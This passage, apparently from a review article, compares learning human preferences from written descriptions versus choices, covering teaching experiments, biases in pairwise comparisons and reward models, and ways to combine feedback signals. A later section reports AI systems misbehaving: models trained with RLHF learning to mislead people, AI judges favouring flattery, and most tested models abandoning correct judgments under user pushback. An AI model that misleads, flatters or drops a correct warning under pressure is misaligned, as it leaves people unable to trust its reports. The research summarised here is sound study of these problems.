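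The subject also affects how many choices a system needs. In Ellis and Huang's test, two choices were worth as much as a prompt, while in the tests with a simulated user, even 16 comparisons per round could be worth less than a message. But the systems had very different amounts to learn. The economic model that predicted 75 per cent of people's choices describes a person's attitude to risk with a single number, and a few choices between lotteries can narrow that number down. One of the car design problems had eleven results, including the car's weight and the force of a crash on the passenger. A person can say in one sentence which of these matter and in which direction, while comparisons reveal it a little at a time.

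Choices can convey as much as writing if the system asks enough questions. They did so in the tests with a simulated user, and the Bayesian model overtook open questions after five minutes of well-chosen pairs about news. A system that can ask only one question will often learn most from a sentence about the person's goals, but choices become more useful if it can ask twenty, because they show how much of one thing the person would give up for another.

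Finally, the tests differ in how well people's words and choices were interpreted. The robot had learned about three qualities in advance and could interpret comments about them. GPT-4 interpreted sentences well but choices badly, while a simple statistical model made better use of similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 interpreted both well, and with it the difference between writing and choosing was only three points. Models that interpret language well make written instructions more useful, but they also make it easier to turn a person's choices into a description, as Claude did for the lotteries. The person can then read and correct the description, which they can't do with a list of clicks.

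## Which preferences are better shown and which better described?

Choices did three points better than prompts in tests with lotteries, but prompts did as well or better in most tests on other subjects. A simple rule would be to point when a preference is categorical and use words when it is graded. This sounds plausible because someone who wants one kind of thing and not another only has to click on an example of the right kind. One way to test the rule is to keep the preference categorical, change something else, and see whether pointing stays simpler.

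### Counting the answers

A person sees eight objects, one for each combination of colour (blue or pink), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow). The person likes some of them and dislikes the rest, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible splits. If a system doesn't know which splits are more likely, each yes-or-no answer about one object halves the number that remain, and it needs eight answers. If the split has a name, the person can describe it in one phrase, such as "the blue ones".

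*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) generalises this kind of count as the *teaching dimension*, the number of labelled examples that a helpful teacher needs for the hardest rule on a list of rules the learner considers possible. It is eight if the list contains all 256 splits, but two if it contains only the six that depend on a single feature. In the second case, a person who likes both a solid blue square and a hollow blue triangle must like blue, because the two shapes have only their colour in common. A few examples are therefore enough if the learner already expects a simple rule.

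Words have limits too, because most of the 256 splits have no short description. Listing the features that a liked object must have ("hollow blue ones") covers 27 of them, counting "everything". Putting "everything except" in front covers another 21. The other 208 need something longer, and for the messiest of them the best description is little more than a list of objects, which has little advantage over clicking.

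### People teaching each other a rule

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people play a game with the same eight kinds of object. The teacher could see which objects added a point and which took one away. The learner could see only the objects' colours, shapes and fills, and had eight seconds per round to collect objects by steering a character around the screen. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent messages or replayed the round as a demonstration while the learner watched. The simplest rules depended on one feature. Harder rules combined features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest were even less regular.

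At the end, learners said what each of the eight objects was worth. Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners gave more correct answers after messages than after demonstrations, and the gap widened as the rules became more complex. Sumers and colleagues' regression implies that messages multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the simplest rules and about 3.5 for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this is weaker.

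Every rule in this game was categorical, with each object either good or bad. Even so, demonstrations worked almost as well as words only when the rule was simple.

A second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, helps explain why. Some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colours, shapes or fills. They couldn't write "the blue ones", so they wrote things like "top left the top 2 are negative". Messages lost their advantage on rules that combined features, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. Even with the simplest rules, pairs using these messages scored fewer points than pairs using demonstrations. One teacher did list the value of every object in every round, so it was still possible to convey the information in words, but few people would go to that trouble.

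The woman with the toast is in a similar position to these teachers, since she can't name what makes a draft good.

With the harder rules in this second experiment, teachers rated demonstrating as easy, but their learners rated the game as hard. Pointing at a better option similarly leaves the system to work out the rule. This saves the person effort, and it works well if the system generalises the way they would.

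### From demonstrations to clicks

Demonstrating differs from pointing at one of several candidates. A teacher's route shows several picks at once, but it also depends on distance, so an object left behind may have been bad or just too far away. A click on the better of two logos conveys less but doesn't have this problem. The teachers also knew exactly what each object was worth, whereas people often have to find out what they like. Complicated rules should still take more examples to convey with clicks, because the system has to infer the rule either way, but the gap between showing and describing may be a different size.

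An experiment by Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, comes closer to pointing, though it involved only neural networks. A teacher network was given the value of each colour and each shape. It could send a student network either two examples, each showing its pick from a set of three objects, or a message of up to ten symbols in a code the networks developed during training. The student then had to choose the best of three objects.

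The student did better with picks when there were three colours and three shapes, but better with messages when there were four, five or six of each. Going from three to six of each raises the number of possible sets of three objects from 84 to 7,140, while the number of colours and shapes to describe only rises from 6 to 12. Two picks therefore cover a smaller share of the sets the student might face, but a message can still convey that red is good.

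Picks did better than messages on the easy task, but this is weak evidence for pointing. With three colours and three shapes, there are only 36 ways to assign the values. Students who received messages did as well as the others on the assignments they had trained on, and fell behind only on new ones. They had probably seen too few cases to develop a code that generalised, and a system that already understands English doesn't have to develop one. The teacher program also chose which sets of three to show, but the café owner can't choose.

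### When the two sides see different things

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used an earlier version of the game, in which objects had values from −10 to 10. Circles were good, triangles were worthless and squares were bad, and colour determined how good a circle was or how bad a square was. The table gives the average final scores of the 164 pairs.

| How the teacher communicated | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
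|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours didn't help on average. A designer who asks an AI system for an "airy" logo may have the same problem if the system has learned nothing that corresponds to "airy". Clicking on the better logo avoids this problem, because the designer and the system are at least referring to the same picture. The system still has to generalise using the features it has learned, so its next logo may surprise the designer.

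This study also best supports the idea that pointing suits categorical preferences. Learners who watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles in general, but only learners whose teachers could describe the colours gave enough weight to the most valuable circles. This suggests that learners could tell from demonstrations which kind of object was valuable, but needed words to learn how valuable it was.

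But the game may explain much of this. The best route usually collected every circle in one corner, whether each was worth two points or eight, so learners rarely saw a teacher make a trade-off that revealed how much each circle was worth.

### When pointing is simpler

Pointing has the clearest advantage when a person recognises a category but has no common name for it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), Wang, Yurechko and colleagues asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: marking comments as "keep" or "remove", writing keyword rules, and writing prompts for a language model. People found marking comments easiest when their preferences were intuitive but hard to define, prompts easiest when they had a clear, general preference, and keyword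 rules easiest when they wanted to avoid a particular topic.

The easier method wasn't more accurate. The prompts caught about 20 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than the filters trained on people's marks, though overall accuracy was about the same. The comparison isn't entirely fair to marking, because a version of GPT-4 applied the prompts while a much simpler program learned from the marks. Marking comments one at a time also differs from choosing between them.

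A name only helps if the user and the system understand it the same way. *Agile Modeling* (2023) gives "gourmet tuna" as an example of a name that people may understand differently. In its study, fourteen users each trained a program in under 30 minutes to recognise a visual category of their own. Other people often understood the category differently from the user, especially when it was more subjective. Soft attributes have the same problem, and a few examples can show which meaning the user has in mind.

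A short description seems to help even people who are learning from examples. In *Comparing methods of category learning*, people learned categories better from pictures whose rules they could state briefly than from pictures of rocket ships, whose rules took more words. Types of rock are harder to describe because they vary gradually in many ways at once. According to *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, verbal descriptions of rocks help learners only sometimes. One possible reason is that a description draws attention to a few features when the category depends on many.

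Pointing also requires a clear example among the candidates. One participant in the filter study wanted to remove calls for violence, but said "there is nowhere I can label these examples". The café owner has the same problem if every logo on the screen is wrong, and clicking the least bad one may mislead the system.

Finally, the person has to recognise the right option quickly, because the effort adds up over many choices. Another participant in the filter study already knew what they wanted and objected to making "50 small decisions" to communicate it.

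### When words are simpler

A rule with an exception is hard to convey by pointing because the exception may rarely come up. Someone who wants a vegetarian restaurant, except when a particular friend is visiting, can say so in a sentence. A system that learns from their choices would have to see choices made during the friend's visits, and then work out that the friend was the reason for them.

Prohibitions are even harder to show. If a mother wants no recipes with nuts, she can reject every nut recipe she sees, but a system can't be sure from twenty rejections that she wouldn't allow almond flour. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which a learner thinks that either none of *m* objects is acceptable or exactly one is. Teaching "none" takes all *m* negative examples, because any object the teacher leaves out could be the exception. If there is an exception,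 a single example identifies it. Most learners would guess long before seeing every case, but a guess isn't good enough for an allergy. Comparisons are worse, because if both recipes contain nuts, she has to favour one or skip the question. She can avoid these problems by telling the system "no nuts, no exceptions".

Descriptions also help more with later choices. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare two kinds of advice to someone picking mushrooms. A guide can name one of the mushrooms in view, which works much like pointing, or say how good or bad a feature such as being blue is. In simulations, naming a mushroom was best if the listener had only one choice to make, but describing a feature was better if the listener would later face other choices alone.

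People seemed to understand this. The researchers asked 99 people to advise tourists by choosing statements from menus. They mostly named a mushroom when the tourist was visiting only one patch of mushrooms, and mostly described features when the tourist would continue to patches they couldn't see. Because the menus supplied the wording, the study shows which kind of advice people think is useful, but not how easily they could produce it. By the same logic, the woman who needs one toast can pick the fourth draft. If she wants the chatbot to write all her speeches, it may be worth working out what she liked about that draft.

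Words can also describe something that isn't present. A guide can warn a tourist about a poisonous mushroom when there are none around, and a customer can ask for a coat with an inside pocket when none of the coats shown has one. The customer couldn't express that preference by clicking, because a person can only point at something on display.

### A little warmer

A short phrase usually gives the direction of a graded preference but not the amount, as with "faster" in the robot study. "A little warmer" may mean one degree to one person and three to another. They can avoid this ambiguity by saying "21 degrees", but they have no similar unit for how sentimental a toast should be.

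Pointing at the better of two options can find a preferred amount in few comparisons. Suppose a restaurant can make a curry at 16 levels of heat, and a customer likes each level less the further it is from their ideal. If they prefer level 8 to level 9, their ideal is in the milder half. Comparing levels 4 and 5 then narrows it to a quarter, so four comparisons are enough to find the right level. Sorting 16 unrelated dishes into liked and disliked would take 16 answers. The curries need fewer because they are ordered by heat, so each comparison rules out half of the remaining levels. Measured by the number of answers needed, pointing suits this graded preference better than an arbitrary categorical one.

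Neighbouring levels taste nearly the same, so the customer will make mistakes when comparing them. Levels 4 and 13 are easier to compare and have the same midpoint, but starting with them only works if the customer's liking falls equally in both directions from their favourite level. When people can take in the whole range at once, as with the brightness of a photograph, a slider lets them point to the right level directly.

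Many categories are also a matter of degree. In the filter study, people struggled to write prompts that separated mild insults from serious attacks, although newer language models may handle this better. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches for borderline images and shows people groups of them that differ in one quality, such as the amount of creamy sauce on a salad. It asks whether each image still counts as, say, healthy food. People can add a comment, such as "too much cream in this salad; a light drizzle can be in-scope", and the system revises a written definition to fit.

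On "healthy food", having people sort images and write comments raised the average score for matching a person's judgements from 0.48 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect. The lower score came from using only the category's name and a short description. People who had to search for borderline images themselves often didn't know where to look. The study involved only nine people, and because they both sorted and commented, it can't show how much each contributed, but it suggests that examples can help people find a limit they hadn't thought about.

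Whether a preference is easier to show or to describe depends more on whether it has a shared name and how clearly the candidates show it. Whether it concerns a kind or an amount makes little difference.

| What the person wants | Simpler channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A window seat | Words | The category has a name that everyone understands |
| A logo in a style they recognise but can't name | Pointing | They can spot it at a glance if the system shows one |
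| Vegetarian restaurants, except when a friend visits | Words | The exception rarely comes up among the candidates |
| No recipes with nuts | Words | Rejecting examples never rules out an exception |
| A coat with a pocket that none of the displayed coats has | Words | There is nothing to point at |
| A room at 21 degrees | Words | A shared scale gives the exact amount |
| A slightly less sentimental toast | Words for the direction, pointing for the amount | The direction has a name, but the amount has no shared scale |

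## How can a person's choices mislead the system?

Even when pointing is simpler than describing, a system can draw the wrong conclusion from a click, because a click looks the same whatever the reason for it. The café owner may click on a logo she dislikes because the other one is worse. She may pick it because it appeared second, or because it looks professional and she doesn't know that it copies a rival's.

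### The least bad candidate

A comparison shows that one candidate is better than another, but not whether either is good. Suppose two logos are worth 2 and 1 to the owner, where anything below 0 is worse than having no logo. With β at 1, the choice model predicts that she'll pick the first 73 per cent of the time. If the logos are worth −1 and −2, the prediction is still 73 per cent, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two values. However many times she chooses between them, the system can't learn that she would rather have no logo.

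A "none of these" button solves this in principle. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) treats the button as one more candidate, with a value of zero. The model then predicts that the owner will press it 9 per cent of the time when she sees the good pair and 67 per cent when she sees the bad pair. A reward model trained on such data can score acceptable candidates above zero and unacceptable ones below it. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its developers removed those cases before training.

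The system can also produce more candidates, but this can backfire when a reward model chooses among them. Rho and Lee had a small language model continue 1,000 film reviews in a positive tone. With one continuation per review, the reward model accepted 104 bad ones. With 32 per review, its choices were better on average, but it accepted 210 bad ones. For some reviews nearly every continuation was bad, and each extra one gave the reward model another chance to overrate a bad one.

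The remedy is to generate continuations in batches of 16, stop once one passes, and set a higher pass mark when there are more candidates. This cut wrong acceptances to 63 and barely lowered average quality. Both versions used a reward model trained with the "none" option, so the improvement came from the new procedure, although the pass mark has a meaning only because of that option. The annotator was a program that measures sentiment, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would use the option, and some might choose it just to avoid a difficult decision.

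### Credit for the wrong quality

Candidates usually differ in several ways. For example, longer answers are often more thorough, so when people favour them, as the raters in PRISM did, their choices don't show the system whether they wanted length or thoroughness.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate such features. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while reward models gave them higher scores (+0.36). Overall, the models disagreed with the majority judgement on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

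The reward models had learned from people's choices between ordinary answers. In a sample of those choices, when only one answer contained jargon, people picked it 54.4 per cent of the time. The jargon may have tended to come with better content, so that the models learned to reward the jargon itself. With lists, however, the models' preferences were closer to people's. People picked the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time in the training data, and in the controlled pairs the models' choices differed from people's only about 15 per cent of the time. A reward model that favours a superficial feature may therefore be accurately reflecting what people like.

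Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models further on artificial pairs that marked the exaggerated version as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell, but only to 32.5 per cent. This remedy also depends on a developer noticing the feature and deciding that people don't really want it.

A correction can also fail because a model's bias is in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models preferred a correct solution to a maths problem over an incorrect one. One model based on Meta's Llama did so 81 per cent of the time when the correct solution was concise but only 56 per cent when it was wordy, so it seems to have penalised length. A correction raised its success with wordy solutions to 76 per cent and left its success with concise ones almost unchanged. An older model, DeBERTa, did much better when the correct solution was wordy. The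 same correction cut its success on those problems from 84 to 47 per cent and didn't help with the concise ones.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty produced neither the increase in confidence nor the drop in accuracy. They argue that superficial features are correlated, so a model that can no longer gain points from one will use another.

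They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, including a score from a written rubric, can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere. To tell them apart, a developer has to train a model with the corrected reward and then check its new answers for several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

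### The display changes the pick

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts. Half read the answers and half heard a synthetic voice speak them. About nine people rated each answer in each format. The two groups favoured the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

Many pairs were close, and two groups of readers would also have disagreed about some of them, so the result doesn't mean that speech reversed nearly half of people's preferences. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner. Still, a separate test found that the format affected preferences, in different directions for different prompts. Longer answers got higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was stronger in text. A company that trains a voice assistant on choices between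 written answers may therefore be teaching it the wrong preferences, though the result might differ for answers written to be spoken.

Both groups also gave higher ratings to whichever answer came second. Nisbett and Wilson had described a similar effect with four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned its position. Random ordering cancels such effects across many people, but not for one person who makes a few choices. For that person, the system can repeat a few comparisons in the opposite order and give less weight to any where the person's choice changes.

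Other candidates on the screen can matter too. Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap laptop with a short battery life and an expensive one with a long battery life. A third laptop costs as much as the expensive one but has a slightly shorter battery life. Nobody should want it, but its presence may make the expensive laptop more attractive. This is the *attraction effect*, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) credits to Huber and colleagues (1982), and the third laptop is a *decoy*. The usual choice model can't produce the effect, because its formula implies:

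P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (value of A − value of B))

The third option doesn't appear in this ratio, so a system that uses the formula will overestimate how much the person cares about battery life. It is less clear how often this happens. According to *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), studies of people found that the effect can be negligible or even reversed, depending on how the decoy compares with the other options. Language models choosing between job candidates also showed the effect, so replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove it. A safer approach is to vary which options appear together.

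### Not noticing a swapped choice

People can fail to notice that someone has switched the option they chose, which is called *choice blindness*. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive face from two photos, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other photo. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13 per cent of cases, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

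Wu (2026) tried this with chatbot answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people picked the better of two answers, and the next page asked for their reasons. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People failed to report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

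The experiment is good evidence against trusting the reasons people give after a choice. It is much weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary, because people had already clicked before the swap. They had no particular reason to suspect the page or to memorise two unfamiliar texts. About 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some who hadn't reported anything wrong still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

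Participants' clicks in the study matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, but with agreement this low, a strong shared preference is unlikely.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers don't reflect any preference at all. They draw on a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that, on some issues, people gave almost random answers when asked the same question months apart. They recommend repeating questions later, changing the wording and swapping the order, then giving less weight to inconsistent answers. In two datasets of people's judgements of AI systems, they found that inconsistency wasn't just random noise. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's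 verdict on whether something was harmful.

Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so this figure doesn't show how many of the changes were improvements. Consistent annotators can also misunderstand what they're being asked to judge. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

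### Finding out how strong a preference is

Whitfill and Slocum measured the strength of preferences by asking people what they would pay. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead propose asking which choice is easier. In a *distinguishability query*, the system shows two pairs of candidates. The person says which pair is easier to judge, then picks the better candidate from that pair only.

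Suppose the café owner sees a muted logo beside a bright one, and a logo with a border beside one without. She says the first pair is easier and picks the muted logo. If larger differences in value are easier to judge, the system can conclude:

value of muted − value of bright > |value of border − value of no border|

Her answers still don't show whether she likes borders. But the system can predict that she'd choose a muted logo with the wrong border over a bright logo with the right one, provided her liking for a logo is the sum of her liking for its colours and its border. Two ordinary clicks would have shown which colours and which kind of border she preferred, but not which feature mattered more to her. Her two answers carry at most two bits in either case, so the query doesn't provide more information in total. It shows which of her preferences is stronger instead of the direction of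 the weaker one.

On standard robot-learning tasks, Feng and colleagues' system learned faster than earlier methods, and people found its questions easier. The method was most promising on simple control problems where the strength of preferences matters a great deal. *DAPPER* (2025), another study of robot learning, gives another reason to let people avoid the harder pair. Its participants called around 60 per cent of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but had no such trouble once the pairs differed enough.

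A choice can be easy for reasons unrelated to its importance. Most people can immediately tell which of two colours they like better, even if they hardly care. Choosing between two long medical reports is hard, even if one contains an error that could kill someone. Distinguishability queries should therefore work best when the two pairs are of the same kind and people can see everything that matters.

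Response time has a similar problem. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* (2024) and other work use it to estimate how strong a preference is, because recording it takes no extra effort from the person. The 2024 paper gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product, so the skips alone hardly distinguish a product that someone nearly bought from one they hated. But people also take longer over longer texts, or when the phone rings. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues call such signals noisy and confounded, but propose a method for learning from them. A slider lets people state the strength of a preference directly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), a slider gave better results on some measures than a simpler form of choice, but people found it slightly harder to use.

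### Changing people to fit the model

The choice model may also be wrong about what people are comparing. A lottery winner gets a better result than a loser, but buying a ticket may have been a poor decision for both. To interpret a person's choice between descriptions of the two, the system must distinguish between a judgment of the result and a judgment of the decision.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 at its destination. People learned these rules and then chose between short clips of the vehicle's path. Suppose the vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin in one clip, and makes three moves towards the destination in the other. The first clip scores −2 and the second −3.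 The standard choice model compares these totals, so it predicts that people will prefer the first clip. But the first vehicle ends up six moves further from its destination than the second, so its moves were worse. An alternative model compares *regret*, how far each path falls short of the best possible play. The regret is 5 points for the first clip and 0 for the second.

The researchers tried to get people to choose as one of the two models assumes, instead of adjusting the model to fit people. The table shows whether their choices were closer to the intended model than a control group's.

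| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards adding up points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's points or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | No reliable change |

The control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people slightly towards adding up points. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as its points. This question reliably moved people towards judging decisions instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of all these effects are uncertain, except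 for those in the first row.

This improves measurement if a right answer exists independently of the question; otherwise, it shapes the answer. In the game, a right answer existed because the researchers had set the points, so they could check how well a system played after learning from people's choices. It usually played better after the intervention. But the system played worse than the one that learned from the control group when people had learned to add up points, even though they did so more faithfully. Making people fit a model therefore isn't enough if their choices then leave out information the system needs.

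No such check exists for the woman choosing between drafts of a toast. Asking "Which draft would you rather read aloud to your father?" may make her answer more accurate, because it reminds her what the draft is for. She would be judging something else if asked "Which draft is better written?" Training her to favour short drafts would make her choices very consistent, but they would reflect the trainer's taste. One could test a new question by checking whether the choices it produces better predict what people later use, keep or regret, rather than whether they fit the formula.

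There is a case for changing the model rather than trying to change how people choose. Even without any intervention, people's choices between clips fitted the regret model fairly well. In the second game, this fit was better than the points model's fit to the choices of people trained to add up points. However, regret is harder to compute because the system has to work out the best possible play. The choice of model matters little when people compare single chatbot answers, because the two models then make much the same predictions. It would matter more for an AI agent that works on a task for hours.

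People may also depart from the choice model on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

### Choosing between things one can't check

All these remedies assume that the person can see what matters. Suppose an AI agent writes two versions of a payment program, one with a clean layout and a security hole, and the other clumsy but safe. A customer who can't read code will pick the first, and a system that learns from the choice will produce more code like it.

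Collecting more choices doesn't correct this kind of error. Accidental mistakes would average out, but suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of picking the version with the hole because it looks better. A majority of five people will be wrong 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 people 98 per cent of the time. More data will therefore make the system more confident in the wrong answer. This limits how well choices work for oversight, since people most need to supervise AI systems on work they can't easily check. Wu cites earlier research in which language models learned through RLHF to mislead people.

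Flattery is a milder case, because people can see it if they look. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, so they showed no clear preference. But the flattery was addressed to someone else, which probably made it easier to resist. AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. These are old models, but the result is a reason to test whether an AI judge favours flattery before using it in place of people.

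An AI assistant could instead help a person choose, for example by pointing out the security hole. This works only if the assistant finds the flaw and sticks to its finding. Wu asked fifteen AI models to choose between answers and then pushed them to change their minds. The test had a design flaw for two of the models. Among the other thirteen, the median model gave in 91 per cent of the time. These models all predate today's strongest ones. An assistant that behaved this way would withdraw a correct warning as soon as the customer said they liked the cleaner version.

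Written criteria can help by making a hidden quality visible. A customer who can't judge a medical answer can require a source for every claim and open a few of them. A programmer can write tests that the payment program must pass, and the customer can see whether it does. A criterion such as "the code must be secure" doesn't help in this way, because someone still has to find out whether the code is secure.

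## How can words and choices be combined into one model of a person's wants?

The customer who needs a payment program could write a requirement, such as "every test must pass," and then choose between two versions that meet it. The system then has to combine the requirement and the choice into one model of what the customer wants. It can treat both as evidence about the same hypotheses, or train a separate reward model on each type of input and merge the scores. It can also use the words to identify which qualities matter and the choices to estimate how much each one counts, or have a language model read both.

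### One formula for every signal

The formula used to interpret the café owner's clicks on logos also works for a sentence or a push. To apply it, Jeon and colleagues specify a candidate set and a *grounding* for each signal. The candidate set contains the things the person could have done instead. The grounding is a function that maps each of those options to something the robot might do. The robot needs a grounding because its reward function scores behaviour, and a sentence such as "keep off the rug" isn't behaviour.

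In the simplest case, a comparison, the person chooses between the two paths shown, and each path stands for itself. With an instruction, the person chooses among all the sentences they might have used, and each sentence stands for every path that complies with it. The value of a sentence is the average value of those paths.

A person can also correct a moving robot by pushing it aside. The options are all the pushes the person could have given. A program turns each push into a path by bending the robot's planned path smoothly through the new position, while keeping the start and end fixed. A person with an off switch chooses between pressing it and doing nothing. Pressing it means the path so far followed by staying still, and doing nothing means the path the robot was about to take.

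Suppose a robot can drive over a rug, drive round it or stay where it is. If its owner wants it to cross the room without touching the rug, driving round is worth 1, staying put 0 and driving over the rug −1. If he wants it to cross and doesn't care about the rug, both routes are worth 1 and staying put is worth 0. If he wants it to stay put, staying is worth 1 and both routes are worth 0.

The table shows how likely each of four signals is under these hypotheses, with β set to 2. It assumes that the owner could have said "keep off the rug", "cross the room" or "stay there", and that his only alternative to the push was to leave the robot alone.

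| Signal | Wants it to cross but spare the rug | Wants it to cross by any route | Wants it to stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the path round the rug over the path across it | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Says "keep off the rug" | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Pushes the robot from the path across the rug to the path round it | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Switches the robot off at the edge of the rug | 88% | 12% | 88% |
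| Belief after all four signals, if all three hypotheses began as equally likely | 89% | 1% | 10% |

To combine the signals, the robot multiplies their probabilities:

P(all signals | wants) = P(signal 1 | wants) × P(signal 2 | wants) × …

The products are about 0.49, 0.007 and 0.05, and rescaling them to sum to 100 per cent gives the last row. Multiplying is correct if the signals are independent given what the owner wants. Each channel can have its own β, since a person may be more reliable in one than another.

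Combining channels is most useful when they leave different questions open. The owner's use of the off switch almost rules out that any route will do, but it doesn't show whether he wants the robot to go round the rug or stay put. His comparison helps to show which of those he wants.

The sentence "keep off the rug" is also evidence against the hypothesis that the owner wants the robot to stay put. A robot that never moves would obey it perfectly, but an owner who wanted that would more likely have said "stay there". Linguists call this kind of inference *pragmatic reasoning*. The result depends on which sentences the robot assumes the owner could have said. If they include "go round the rug", he has a 22 per cent chance of saying "keep off the rug" whether he wants the robot to spare the rug or stay put. The final probability that he wants it to cross and spare the rug then drops from 89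 to 78 per cent, although his words and choices are the same.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same method to less obvious signals. Studies have found that people praise or scold a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so a scolding stands for a comparison between what the robot did and what the person expected. How a person chooses to give feedback is also informative. If someone uses the off switch when they could have pushed the robot or spoken to it, that suggests stopping was the better response.

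The framework makes very different signals comparable, but somebody has to write down the options and the grounding for each one. This is manageable for a switch with two positions but not for a chatbot, because nobody can list everything a person might have typed.

### A reward model for each channel

A developer can avoid some of this work by training a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and combining their scores in an *ensemble*. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tried this with six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. No people took part. Programs generated 10,000 items of each kind of feedback per environment from the true scores and from expert players.

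| Feedback | What the program supplied | Loss used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Squared error |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Choice model |
| Demonstration | A clip of expert behaviour, treated as better than random behaviour | Choice model |
| Correction | An expert's improved version of a clip, treated as better than the original | Choice model |
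| Description | The average score for a group of similar situations and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups | Choice model |

A *loss* is a measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Squared error is the squared difference between the predicted and supplied scores. The choice-model loss is −log P(preferred option), which is small when the reward model gives the preferred option a high probability.

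Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and the two descriptive kinds generally did best. But each "description" was a number, the exact average score for one of 10,000 groups. No person could supply these scores, so their success isn't evidence for instructions in natural language.

Metz and colleagues combined the six reward models either by taking a plain average or by giving more influence to models whose predictions were less uncertain. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the ensemble matched the best single kind of feedback and clearly beat the average performance of the six kinds used individually. With Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it did no better than that average and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a selection of feedback types worked better than all six together.

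Combining the models therefore didn't beat the best single type in either case. It could still help a developer who doesn't know in advance which type will be best, but the Walker2d result shows that combining them doesn't help reliably.

A weakness of this approach is that each model must score options its own data doesn't cover, without drawing on the other models' data. A model trained only on uses of the off switch must still score the path round the rug, even if it has no evidence about that path. A plain average gives this guess as much weight as a score based on hundreds of comparisons. Weighting scores by certainty solves the problem only if the models measure certainty accurately, and Metz and colleagues suspect that theirs measured it poorly.

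### Words for the qualities, choices for the weights

People can often name the qualities they care about but not the exact weight they give each one, so a system can learn the qualities from their words and the weights from their choices.

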